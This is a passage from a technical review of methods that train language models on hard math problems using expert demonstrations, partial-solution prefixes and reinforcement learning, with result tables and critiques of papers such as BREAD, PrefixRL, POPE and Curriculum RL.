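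BREAD (Branched Rollouts from Expert Anchors) avoids the long walk by starting from positions the expert visited. The version in the proof begins at the expert's last stop before the goal and saves the first successful ending. It then moves back one stop at a time, joining each new stretch to the saved ending. With $n$ attempts per stop and a limit of at least $5c^2K^2/T$ moves, it succeeds with probability at least $1-Te^{-n}$. The constant $c$ measures how uneven the expert's jumps are, and equals 1 if they are all the same length.

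In one example, an expert crosses a line of 1,000 positions in 200 jumps of five, with a limit of 25,000 moves. BREAD has at least a 99% chance of success with 2,000 attempts, ten from each of the expert's stops. Reinforcement learning after SFT has less than a 0.01% chance of earning even one reward in 22,000 attempts.

Real models differ from the ones in the proof. A language model gives every token some probability, so SFT always changes it, and the version of BREAD in the proof memorises endings instead of updating a network. But imitation can still make small models worse. After SFT on 1,000 hard problems with DeepSeek-R1's solutions, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 25.8% to 12.1% on GPQA. Guessing would be expected to score 25%, so the model must often have failed to produce a usable answer.

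BREAD first samples eight ordinary rollouts and makes a normal GRPO update if any of them succeeds. If all eight fail, it divides the expert solution into ten parts, adds the first half to the prompt and samples again. It lengthens this opening if every attempt still fails and shortens it if every attempt succeeds, until a group of rollouts contains both successes and failures. The update applies only to the text the model wrote. POPE chooses its openings once, before training, whereas BREAD searches again whenever the model fails, so its openings get shorter as the model improves. This search requires up to a few extra groups of rollouts for each failed problem.

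| Model and problems | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO | BREAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 59.0 | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, MATH | 68.1 | 84.6 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, NuminaMath | 34.7 | 24.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, NuminaMath | 47.5 | 53.7 | 64.7 |

BREAD matched the two-stage recipe on MATH and beat it by more than 10 points on NuminaMath, a harder collection. With the larger model, it used expert openings on 19% of MATH samples and 37% of NuminaMath samples, and on NuminaMath it reached the two-stage recipe's best accuracy in a quarter of the training steps. With the smaller model, BREAD beat plain GRPO by only 1.4 points on NuminaMath, so expert openings helped that model little, though SFT had harmed it.

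Zhang and colleagues also collected 500 problems that the 3-billion-parameter model failed in all three attempts after SFT. They trained it on 400 and tested it on the other 100, and only BREAD clearly improved its results. A model can fail three times on a problem it sometimes solves, but this one learned so little from the other methods that many of the problems must have been hard for it.

### What PrefixRL's theorems guarantee

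PrefixRL, the method that *Reuse your FLOPs* introduces, uses fixed openings and never trains on them. Its objective adds up the expected rewards on two sets of problems:

$$J_{\text{pre}}(\pi)=\sum_{x'\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x')}[r(x',y)]+\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ contains the original problems. $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}$ contains the same problems, but the model's answer already starts with the first part of a correct solution (the prefix). The model continues from the prefix, and the update masks the prefix tokens so that they contribute no gradient.

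Adding the prefixed problems changes what training maximises, so the model with the highest total reward across both sets of problems might not be the best on the original ones. The paper's consistency theorem rules this out if every borrowed solution earns the full reward and if some setting of the model's parameters reproduces all of these solutions with certainty. The second condition is called realizability. A model with those parameters gets a perfect score on both sets, so any model that maximises the total must also be perfect on the original problems.

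The theorem does not cover imperfect models. Suppose there are 3,000 prefixed problems and 1,000 original ones. A model that solves every prefixed problem and half of the originals scores 3,500. A model that solves 90% of the prefixed problems and 75% of the originals scores only 3,450, although it is better at the original problems, which are the ones that matter.

A further theorem bounds how far training ends up from the best possible model. After $T$ updates with $N$ completions each, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

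$$\max_\pi J(\pi)-J(\bar\pi_T)\le O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\text{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_0)}{T}}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{T|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}}\right)$$

Here $J$ is the reward on the original problems alone, and $\bar\pi_T$ is the average of the policies produced during training. The first term depends on how unlikely the borrowed solutions are under the base model $\pi_0$, and $\mu$ is the policy that reproduces those solutions. The second term is the error from using $N$ completions to estimate how promising each position is, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of candidate functions for this estimate.

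If the solutions come from sampling the base model up to $R$ times per problem, the paper estimates the divergence $\text{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_0)$ to be on the order of $\log R$. Raising $R$ from a thousand to a million would only double the number of updates needed for the same first term. This estimate looks too low because it treats $\mu$ as the base model restricted to its successes, while the theorem assumes that $\mu$ writes one solution with certainty. Under that assumption, the divergence is the base model's total loss on the solution. For 10,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.3, that is 3,000, whereas $\log 1{,}000$ is only 6.9.

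The paper also proves a worst-case gap between PrefixRL and ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same puzzle as the 20-step example, in which the learner must find a hidden string of $H$ binary choices. After $M$ attempts without prefixes, a learner's expected success rate is at most about $M/2^H$. For 20 steps and 10,000 attempts, this limit is about 1%. PrefixRL's bound has no exponential term because the learner can start from any point along the correct string.

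Some of these conditions are easier to meet than others. A program can confirm that each solution earns the reward, although a solution with the right answer may still contain faulty steps. Realizability is plausible when the model itself wrote the solutions, but BREAD's theory rules it out for a small student with a strong expert. The experiments differ most from the proof in their starting points. The proof lets the learner start anywhere in a solution, while the experiments used three prefixes per problem, none shorter than 40% of the solution. In the 20-step example, a learner that had mastered everything after step 8 would still need about 256 attempts to guess the first eight steps.

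### A thousand problems with no success in 512 attempts

The main experiments began with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because it is not a reasoning model, the researchers first trained it with SFT on OpenThoughts, a public collection of long reasoning solutions. They then chose 1,000 competition problems that this distilled model had failed to solve in any of 512 attempts.

The solutions to these problems came from the distilled model, not an expert. The researchers sampled it until it had solved each problem once, so a pass@512 of zero here means a low success rate, not an impossible problem. They cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length and trained on the resulting 3,000 prefixed problems together with the 1,000 originals. *PROS* describes a related way to save computation by continuing from promising openings of the model's own earlier rollouts.

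Finding the solutions takes a lot of computation. If a typical problem took 1,000 attempts, the search would require a million rollouts, whereas 400 updates with eight rollouts for each of 128 problems require about 410,000. The comparison therefore includes the search in PrefixRL's computation and gives every method the same total.

On the original versions of the training problems, PrefixRL was about twice as efficient as the strongest baseline, SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Its final accuracy was 45 points higher for the distilled Llama and 30 points higher for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Plain reinforcement learning improved slowly, even with 64 rollouts per problem. Each update also took less compute with prefixes, because the model had less left to write and a batch contained less than half as many sampled tokens as in plain reinforcement learning.

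This baseline is much weaker than the two-stage recipe that Limozin and colleagues tested. Its SFT stage used only 1,000 solutions that the model had found itself, which made the model's outputs much less varied, while theirs used 46,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1. PrefixRL evidently makes better use of a small set of the model's own correct solutions than this baseline does. It remains unclear whether PrefixRL would also beat SFT on a large set of expert solutions, and the distilled Llama had already been through such a stage before the experiment.

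PrefixRL also helped on held-out contests. After training with it, the distilled Llama's pass@1 was 61.3% on AIME 2025 and 49.4% on HMMT 2025. The paper compares these scores with 38.2% and 29.2% but doesn't name the model that produced the lower scores. It was probably the distilled Llama either before reinforcement learning or after standard reinforcement learning, since the paper's chart shows both. It was not the model trained with SFT followed by reinforcement learning, which PrefixRL beat by only 12 points on AIME 2025 with the same amount of computation.

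The paper also describes a lead on AIME 2025 that generally widens with more attempts, reaching 18 points at eight attempts and 28 at 64. But the lead at one attempt is 23 points, larger than at eight, so these figures may not all refer to the same baseline.

### Learning the start by practising the end

PrefixRL's theory does not fully account for its gains, because the model trains from so few starting points. To isolate the effect of prefixes, *Reuse your FLOPs* removed the original problems from training and kept only prefixed ones. Accuracy rose first at the prefix lengths used in training, then at shorter ones, and eventually on problems with no prefix. The paper calls this back-generalization. When training used only very long prefixes, the effect was slower but still measurable after 800 steps. In BREAD's experiments, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct similarly improved on problems without hints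 when trained with the first 40% of expert solutions as hints.

POPE's explanation of why hints help accounts for part of this. A model that is better at finishing solutions succeeds more often when it reaches a promising partial solution by itself. *Reuse your FLOPs* makes the stronger claim that practising the end of a solution also changes how the model begins one. This is possible because a network uses the same parameters throughout a solution.

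The evidence comes from tracking which methods a model mentions while it trains on a single hard problem. More than half of the prefixed prompts referred to the Erdős–Gallai theorem, a result about which patterns of connections a network can have. At first, nearly 90% of the model's continuations mentioned it too. That share fell steadily during training, while mentions of a theorem of Dirichlet rose from under 2%. The same shift appeared when the model answered the problem without a prefix, a form of the problem it never trained on. The model therefore dropped the method in its prefix for one that earned more reward. This is a keyword count on one problem, and naming a theorem is different from using it, but simple copying of the prefix would have produced the opposite trend.

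Another experiment replaced the prefix with a different problem and its full solution. The model trained on a problem about scheduling games in a sports league, with a solved problem about friendships among 300 people in the prompt. Both problems are about when every member of a group can have the same number of links. After this training, pass@4 reached 63% on the league problem and 60% on the friendship problem. With training on the league problem alone, pass@4 reached only 18% on that problem, and the friendship problem benefited little. Putting an unrelated geometry problem in the prompt did not give a similar boost.

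The probability the model assigned to the friendship solution it was shown barely changed, so it did not seem to have memorised that text. The paper suggests that the model, while working on one problem, backtracks into reasoning similar to what the other requires, and that rewards for this reasoning carry over to the other problem. This is speculation, and three problems are too few to show how closely related two problems must be for this to happen.

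PrefixRL also puts its prefixes at the start of the answer and doesn't train on their tokens, yet it gains a great deal. This casts doubt on position as the reason Prefix-RFT gained nothing from untrained prefixes. The share of training that uses prefixes may matter more. Prefix-RFT used one in only one rollout in eight, while three-quarters of PrefixRL's training problems, all of them hard, had prefixes.

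### Prefixes from another model

The distilled Llama learned about as much from prefixes by Qwen3-4B-Instruct as from its own, on the training problems and on AIME 2025. Qwen's solutions also took less computation to find. Llama's prefixes took more computation to find and helped Qwen less. The paper's explanation is that a weaker model's solutions are less likely to reveal a useful strategy.

Prefix length also mattered more when the prefixes came from another model. When Llama trained only on prefixed problems and nearly all the prefixes were long stretches of Qwen's solutions, it improved only slightly on the original problems, even after 800 steps. With such prefixes, the model trains from partial solutions it would seldom produce itself, so the paper recommends cutting another model's solutions at a wide range of points.

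## When imitating demonstrations helps and when it does harm

Limozin and colleagues found that SFT followed by reinforcement learning produced better mathematics scores than any mixed-policy method they compared it with. *POPE* and *Reuse your FLOPs*, which use partial solutions as starting points, both report that an SFT stage damages exploration. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the three studies imitated very different solutions, trained different kinds of models and measured different things.

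### Imitating 256 solutions

*POPE* compares SFT with reinforcement learning for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the paper's set of 256 hard problems. One SFT model imitated complete solutions. The other imitated the openings that POPE uses as hints, each followed by a successful ending that the base model had generated.

| Training on the hard problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@16 |
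|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 77.3 | 29.1 | 53.0 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 81.4 | 31.0 | 63.8 |
| SFT on complete solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 64.1 | 24.5 | 48.1 |
| SFT on openings and own endings | 5.1 | 24.5 | 38.1 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 50.9 |
| POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 82.6 | 37.8 | 67.5 |

Imitating complete solutions lowered the model's AIME 2025 score by 14 points at one attempt and 13 points at 16. When the model wrote its own endings, it lost 10 points at one attempt and nothing at 16. It could still solve as many problems in 16 attempts, but each attempt was less likely to succeed. A loss of variety would have the opposite effect, lowering the score at 16 attempts but not at one.

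The paper is inconsistent about whether these SFT scores come before or after reinforcement learning. It introduces both baselines as SFT followed by standard reinforcement learning, but later presents reinforcement learning on top of SFT as a further experiment. It reports that this experiment brought virtually no gain over plain reinforcement learning in the number of hard problems solved. That would be an odd description of a drop from 32.9% to 24.5%, so the scores in the table probably come from SFT alone.

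If so, the model that scored 2.0% was trained only by imitation, and the one that scored 13.6% only by reinforcement learning. Imitation helped a little on these hard problems, since the base model scored 0.6%. The AIME results are stronger evidence of harm, because there imitation lowered the score below the base model's.

Memorisation can't explain the 2.0%, although *POPE* warns that several passes over the same solutions make a model memorise them. The solutions contain the answers to the hard problems in the table, so a model that had memorised them would score far higher. Training also lasted only six updates (three passes over one solution per problem, with 128 solutions per update).

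The solutions themselves may have been poor models to imitate. One that the paper prints as human-written answers a question about the smallest set of distinct numbers in which every number is the sum of $k$ others. It states that suitable numbers exist and that smaller sets fail, but it gives neither the numbers nor an argument, and then announces the answer, $k+4$. Imitating such a text teaches a model to assert results that it would otherwise try to derive. (Not all the solutions were human. The paper also prints one by Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

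A software bug is a less likely cause. The SFT models were trained with TRL, one of the libraries that the DeepSpeed bug can affect. But the bug only occurs when the optimizer is on the CPU, and the paper's listed settings don't mention that option. The bug also discards most of each batch, which should mainly weaken imitation, whereas here imitation had a large effect in the wrong direction.

### When the model's attempts become alike

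The SFT baseline in *Reuse your FLOPs* imitated the model's own correct solutions, one for each of 1,000 hard problems. Entropy dropped sharply after SFT and kept falling during reinforcement learning, to values as low as 0.01. SFT improved pass@1 after reinforcement learning, but pass@64 started to decline after about 100 updates.

An entropy of 0.01 nats per token is so low that, if every token were a choice between two options, the model would assign about 99.9% probability to the likelier one. But entropy adds up over a text, and 10,000 such tokens have a total of 100 nats, equal to the entropy of 144 fair coin tosses. That leaves room for many different wordings. Low entropy therefore doesn't prove that the model had only one approach left, and the decline in pass@64 is better evidence that it had lost some.

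Despite this, SFT followed by reinforcement learning was the strongest baseline in the paper, ahead of plain reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that a small SFT stage hurts performance at large $k$ and that prefixes avoid this harm, but it doesn't show that the model would have done better without SFT.

*POPE* found a similar collapse when reinforcement learning started from the model trained on openings and its own endings. The paper's explanation is that success on hard problems is already rare, so a model seldom succeeds if its attempts all start in nearly the same way.

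In Limozin and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, entropy stayed roughly constant throughout reinforcement learning on both Qwen and Llama. However, they scored their models on average accuracy, so they could have missed a loss of rare solutions. The two findings are compatible because SFT can raise pass@1 and lower pass@64 in the same model.

The form of the SFT loss may explain why small sets are risky. If each problem has one solution, the loss is lowest when the model reproduces that solution with certainty, which means zero entropy. If each problem has $m$ different solutions, the loss is lowest when the model gives each a probability of $1/m$. The loss and entropy over the whole text are then both $\log m$. For 23 solutions that is 3.1, which is small compared with a total of 100, but it is concentrated at the points where the solutions diverge. More passes bring the model closer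 to this optimum, while a model that sees tens of thousands of solutions a few times each stays far from it.

### How the experiments differ

| | Limozin and colleagues | *POPE*, complete solutions | *POPE*, own endings | *Reuse your FLOPs* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the solutions | DeepSeek-R1 | Humans and Gemini 2.5 Pro | The same for openings, the model for endings | The model itself |
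| Length and style | Long reasoning, about 4,200 tokens | Short written solutions | Short opening, then the model's reasoning | Long reasoning, up to 16,384 tokens |
| Number of problems | 46,000 | 256 | Up to 256 | 1,000 |
| Passes over the data | 3 | 3 | 3 | Not reported |
| Did the model already reason at length? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The number of passes was the same, but the amount of training was very different. With 64 solutions per update, three passes over 46,000 solutions take about 2,160 updates, while the POPE comparison used six. The training on 46,000 solutions also had a peak learning rate five times higher.

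The first column differs from the others in nearly everything that could matter. The favourable result comes from training on many long solutions with a model that had never learned to write them, while the unfavourable results come from few solutions and a model that already reasoned well. Other experiments change fewer things at a time, so they are better for telling the explanations apart.

### Unfamiliar style

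Imitation might do harm because the expert writes differently from the model. The two SFT models in the POPE comparison support this, since replacing most of the human text with the model's own writing raised pass@1 from 2.0% to 5.1% on the hard problems, from 33.9% to 38.1% on AIME, and from 24.5% to 30.1% on HMMT. The model's endings were probably also better reasoned than the human ones, so the gain may not come from style alone.

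In the CHORD experiments, SFT lowered accuracy before raising it. A model may need many updates to recover from such a dip, and after six it would still be near the start of it. But accuracy recovers only if the solutions are worth learning from. Training longer on short human solutions might only teach the model to write short solutions.

Style can't explain the loss of variety in *Reuse your FLOPs*, because the model itself wrote every imitated solution. When the researchers used the same solutions as extra rollouts in reinforcement learning, with a correction for the difference between the current model and the one that wrote them, the gradient spiked and the training reward collapsed. A model can be very unlikely to repeat a solution it once wrote, especially one that took hundreds of attempts to find.

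The distilled Llama in that paper had already been through a much larger SFT stage, with up to five passes over the data. The researchers kept the earliest checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out solutions, and that model still had enough variety to improve with reinforcement learning. Training it on 1,000 extra solutions then removed most of that variety. This suggests that the small size of the second set mattered more than the use of SFT, although the model was also in a different state when the second round of SFT began.

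### What the model already knows

The best-controlled evidence on starting ability comes from Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint they trained one copy with reinforcement learning, one with SFT and one with SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

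On grade-school problems (GSM8K), reinforcement learning alone matched the two-stage recipe from about 10 billion pretraining tokens onwards. On the harder MATH problems, it stayed behind at every checkpoint. Repeating the pretraining with 10 billion extra tokens of mathematics narrowed the gap on MATH substantially. Increasing the model to 4 billion parameters on the original data did not close it.

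So the benefit of SFT depended on how much relevant material the model had already been trained on. This fits the results of Limozin and colleagues, whose two-stage recipe had its largest lead on Llama, the model with the least mathematics in its pretraining. It also fits POPE, whose model already solved 48% of AIME 2025 problems and had little to learn from a few hundred short solutions.

The comparison is less reliable for the earliest checkpoints. For those trained on 4 to 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning failed with some random seeds, and the paper reports the runs that worked. In one failed run, the training reward looked almost identical to a successful run's, yet the model learned little more than the required answer format. An SFT stage might be worth adding for these checkpoints just to make the outcome predictable.

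Bansal and colleagues also varied the number of solutions per problem. Their main SFT runs used one, chosen at random, while others used all of them, about 23 on average. With all the solutions, SFT alone had the best pass@8 and pass@32 on GSM8K, ahead of reinforcement learning alone and the two-stage recipe. Adding reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 but lowered the scores at larger $k$. This supports the idea that training on varied solutions helps keep a model's outputs varied, though the runs with all the solutions also trained on far more text.

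SFT also lowered the average score on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, whether the training data had one solution per problem or many. Reinforcement learning left these scores almost unchanged.

Bansal and colleagues found that after SFT on one solution per problem, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K but slightly lowered pass@32, whereas reinforcement learning straight from the checkpoint raised both. They conclude that SFT, not reinforcement learning, restricts exploration. But SFT had already raised pass@32 a great deal, and the two routes ended at about the same level. The later decline reversed a little of SFT's gain and doesn't show that SFT left the model worse off.

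### Whether SFT scores predict the final result

Reinforcement learning takes far more computation than SFT, so developers would like to choose among SFT models before running it. The obvious choice is the model with the highest score, and this worked for Limozin and colleagues. Their corrected SFT model scored higher than the one trained with the software bugs, began reinforcement learning with a higher reward, and finished with a higher score.

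*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* reports cases where the order reverses. Both results make sense if pass@1 is more useful for spotting a badly trained model than for ranking well-trained ones.

Suppose one SFT model always solves half of the training problems and never solves the other half, while a second model solves each problem in 20% of its attempts. Their pass@1 scores are 50% and 20%. But with eight rollouts per problem, the first model's groups contain either all successes or all failures, so they give GRPO no learning signal. The second model gets at least one success in 83% of its groups, nearly always alongside some failures. Its pass@8 is therefore 83%, against 50% for the first, so pass@8 correctly ranks the second model as the better starting point for GRPO.

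Some evidence supports using pass@k in this way. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards, on both GSM8K and MATH. But these were pretrained checkpoints without SFT, and the later ones were better at mathematics in general, so pass@k may not distinguish between two SFT models made from the same checkpoint. Ding and colleagues' rule of watching the loss on held-out demonstrations has more direct support, because they tested it for deciding when to end an SFT stage.

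### Keeping variety during SFT

The simplest way to protect exploration is to stop SFT early. *POPE* argues that this creates another problem, because the half-trained model becomes uncertain and can't write reliably in either its own style or the expert's, and *Reuse your FLOPs* warns that such a model explores at random. But neither paper gives scores for a model stopped early. The distilled Llama's large SFT stage, which ended at the lowest held-out loss, suggests that a good stopping point exists when there is enough data.

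Another option is to change the loss. ReLIFT, for example, subtracts a small entropy bonus with weight $\alpha = 0.0001$. Suppose only two next tokens are possible and the demonstrations always use the same one, to which the model gives probability $p$. The loss is then

$$-\log p - \alpha H(p)$$

and it is lowest where

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{\alpha p}$$

With $\alpha = 0.0001$, the right-hand side is about 10,000, so the best $p$ is almost exactly 1. Keeping $p$ at 90% would require an $\alpha$ of about 0.5, 5,000 times larger. A bonus as small as ReLIFT's could not stop repeated training on a few solutions from pushing their probability close to 1. ReLIFT needs the bonus less because it takes only occasional SFT steps and draws on new failures as training goes on.

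A bonus that large would also keep the model uncertain about tokens that should be certain, such as the digits of a sum. Using more solutions per problem avoids this trade-off because it spreads probability only where correct solutions differ. The results with 23 solutions make this the best-supported way to preserve variety, but few hard problems come with that many.

### Averaging the two updates

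SFT can also continue during reinforcement learning, so that each counteracts the other's side effects. Bansal and colleagues tested a simple version in June 2026. At every step they compute one update from a batch of rollouts and another from a batch of demonstrations, both starting from the same parameters, and apply the average:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{RL}} + \Delta_{\text{SFT}}\right)$$

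Each update has its own Adam optimizer. In methods that add the two losses, such as CHORD, a single optimizer receives only the combined gradient, and the loss with the larger gradient can dominate. Because Adam adjusts for gradient size, separate optimizers largely remove this imbalance. Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, because the size of each update also depends on its learning rate. In the separate runs, the learning rate for SFT was 40 times the rate for reinforcement learning.

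With one demonstration per problem, averaging gave a higher pass@32 than reinforcement learning alone, SFT alone or the two-stage recipe at every pretraining checkpoint. It also kept the model's scores outside mathematics about as high as reinforcement learning alone did. According to the paper's abstract, averaging is best on all metrics, but in the results section its pass@1 is lower than that of either reinforcement learning or SFT alone.

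The result suggests that imitation need not destroy variety when reinforcement learning runs alongside it. For developers who care about performance on a single attempt, it is weak evidence against the two-stage recipe, and it comes from a 1-billion-parameter model. The experiment does not show how averaging compares with LUFFY or the other mixed-policy methods.

### Letting the model teach itself

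In self-distillation from demonstrations, the same model plays both teacher and student. The teacher sees the problem and a worked solution $z$, while the student sees only the problem. The student writes an attempt, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's at every position:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_t \text{KL}\Bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\,\Big\|\,\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x, z, y_{<t})\Bigr)\right]$$

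Here $\bar\theta$ is a copy of the parameters that stays fixed during the update. The student trains on text it currently generates, so it learns what to do in positions it reaches, and it never has to reproduce the expert's wording. Unlike GRPO, the method provides a training signal even when every attempt fails.

Training a model to imitate a copy of itself that has been given the solution also has risks. The copy, or teacher, may jump to the answer, and a student trained to imitate this will learn to guess. The loss can also reduce variety, because it penalises the student for choosing options the teacher considers unlikely but hardly penalises it for ignoring options the teacher considers likely. And if the model can't follow the solution, having access to it won't make the teacher any better than the student.

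None of the studies compared here tested self-distillation, but two of their baselines come close. POPE's own-ending model imitated text that it had written after reading part of a solution. This did less harm than imitating complete solutions, but it still lowered the AIME score by 10 points. The SFT baseline in *Reuse your FLOPs* imitated text that the model had written without any help, and its outputs still became less varied. So having the model write the text isn't enough to prevent harm. If self-distillation works better, the reason must be that the text is fresh or that the teacher supplies probabilities for every option instead of a single correct token. The Survo experiments suggest that these probabilities are valuable, since matching them helped a small model where hints alone did not, but the teacher in those experiments was a stronger model.

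### An experiment that would decide

The model's starting ability is the best-supported explanation for when SFT helps, because Bansal and colleagues changed only the pretraining data. Small demonstration sets with one solution per problem are the most likely cause of lost variety. Unfamiliar style probably explains part of the immediate drop in accuracy in the POPE comparison, but no experiment has separated its effect from those of solution quality and short training.

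A crossed experiment could separate the effects of the starting model, the kind of solution it imitates, and the number of solutions. It would use two versions of one model, from before and after training on long reasoning. Separate copies of each version would undergo supervised fine-tuning on short human solutions, long solutions by a stronger model, or the version's own correct solutions, all to the same problems. Each kind of solution would be tested with a set of 256 and a set of 46,000. Every fine-tuned model would then go through the same reinforcement learning run, as would controls that had skipped fine-tuning.

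Three passes over the large set include as many examples as about 540 passes over the small one, so the researchers would have to train on the small set for three passes and, in separate runs, for 540. That makes 18 SFT models, each ideally trained with several random seeds. The researchers would measure pass@1, pass@256 and entropy on held-out hard problems, before and after reinforcement learning.

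If unfamiliar style causes the harm, training on the model's own solutions should do no harm with either set size. If repetition causes it, 540 passes over 256 solutions should lower pass@256 no matter who wrote them, and three passes should not. If starting ability matters most, the version that can't yet reason at length should gain a lot from the stronger model's solutions, while the other version should gain little from them or get worse. The scores from before reinforcement learning would also show whether pass@1 or pass@256 is better for choosing which SFT model to continue with.

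## Whether demonstrations let a model solve problems its base could not

Papers on training with demonstrations often report that a model has gone beyond its base model. This can mean that its average score is higher, that it solves more of its training problems, or that it solves unseen problems that the base model fails even with many attempts (large $k$). Only the last shows an expansion that generalises. Sharpening alone can raise the average score, even while the model loses rare solutions, and a model can solve more training problems by memorising their answers.

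The scores for LUFFY, HPT and the corrected two-stage recipe are averages, so they don't show whether the trained models solved problems their base models could not. POPE's hints also raised pass@16 on HMMT 2025, and PrefixRL reports a lead over its baseline at 64 attempts. But a model that fails a problem 16 or even 64 times may still solve it occasionally.

### A few demonstrations at the edge of reach

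A direct test at 256 attempts came in June 2026 from Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Their method, boundary-aware Curriculum RL, goes through three steps in each of three rounds:

1. Sample up to 256 solutions to each training problem, with three random seeds, and record which attempt succeeds first. The average position sorts the problems into Easy (first attempt), Medium (2–8), Hard (9–32), Frontier (33–256) and Beyond (no success).
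2. Choose about 10 Frontier and 10 Beyond problems, have a teacher model write solutions, and run SFT on them. The teacher's instructions ask for a check halfway through, a look at an alternative method and a final review.
3. Run GRPO on a range of groups that keeps enough problems the model sometimes solves and otherwise favours the hardest ones.

In practice, each round had 20 to 43 demonstrations, for a training set of 1,948 problems. The table gives average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500.

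| Model | Base | Plain RLVR | Curriculum RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |

Across the five models, Curriculum RL raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The plain RLVR average includes a gain of 14 points on Qwen3-8B and a loss of 15 on Llama. On Qwen3-8B, plain RLVR did better than Curriculum RL on two of the three benchmarks.

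Most of the gain came from AIME, where scores rose by about 12 points on average, compared with 5.5 on MATH-500. On a 30-problem exam, 12 points is fewer than four problems. Curriculum RL never scored below the base model on either AIME exam, so the gain is unlikely to be pure chance. However, all five models were tested on the same 60 problems, so their results are not independent.

Cai and colleagues also count individual problems. The five base models left 538 problems unsolved in total, and 226 of these became solvable after training. The figure of 226 overstates the progress, because a base model would solve some of the problems it had failed if given another 256 attempts. The drop in total unsolved problems, from 538 to 350, is a fairer measure. Even these counts are doubtful in places, since the paper lists 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but the model's pass@256 scores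 imply 53.

### What the curriculum result leaves open

The paper does not report a run with SFT alone or a run with the same three rounds but no demonstrations, so the gain could come from the teacher's solutions, the choice of training problems or extra training.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's first round of training suggests that much of the change was not new mathematics. The model was trained to imitate 25 solutions and then trained with GRPO only on Beyond problems, and the number of Easy training problems rose from 141 to 1,070. Twenty-five solutions are unlikely to have taught the mathematics for 900 other problems. They may have taught the model to finish its answers and format them as the checker expects.

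The base scores also seem to understate what the models can do. Qwen3-8B scored 0% on both AIME exams with one attempt and 12.2% on AIME 2025 with 256. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists a single-attempt score of 67.3% on AIME 2025 for Qwen3-8B when it reasons at length. If both papers used the same release, the 33.3% that the model reached in 256 attempts after Curriculum RL is less than half of what it can score in one. The DeepSeek model in the table learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1-0528, but it scored 0% on AIME 2024 and only 15.2% on MATH-500.

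A low token limit could explain such scores by cutting off a reasoning model before it answers, but the paper does not state its limit. If the limit is the cause, a few short demonstrations could raise pass@256 just by teaching the model to finish in time.

A model that finishes its answers also gets more chances to guess. Random guessing on AIME would give a pass@256 of about 23%. After Curriculum RL, the DeepSeek model scored 20.0% and 16.7% on the two exams, both below this level. The two Qwen2.5 models scored 46% to 63%, which guessing can only partly explain. These scores are the paper's best evidence for expansion.

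### Filtering out lucky answers

*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a very large $k$ rewards repeated guessing, and its evaluation stops at $k = 32$. At that limit, random guessing would score only 3%. But a smaller $k$ also makes it easier to mistake an occasional success for a new ability.

Another remedy is CoT-Pass@k, which counts a solution only if a language model also approves the reasoning. But language models are unreliable judges of reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) cites a test in which leading models rated as flawless up to half of the solutions that had valid answers but deliberately invalid reasoning.

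Coding problems largely avoid this difficulty. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned from demonstrations, and added reinforcement learning. The trained model solved problems that the distilled model had failed in all 64 attempts, 30 on one version of LiveCodeBench and 23 on another. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) repeated the comparison with a stronger SFT model. On each version, the model trained with reinforcement learning still solved more than ten problems that the SFT model had failed in all 128 attempts.

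These are unseen problems, so the results suggest that reinforcement learning can extend what demonstrations have taught, but they don't show how much of the improvement over the original pretrained model came from each stage.

### Prompts, token limits and leaked problems

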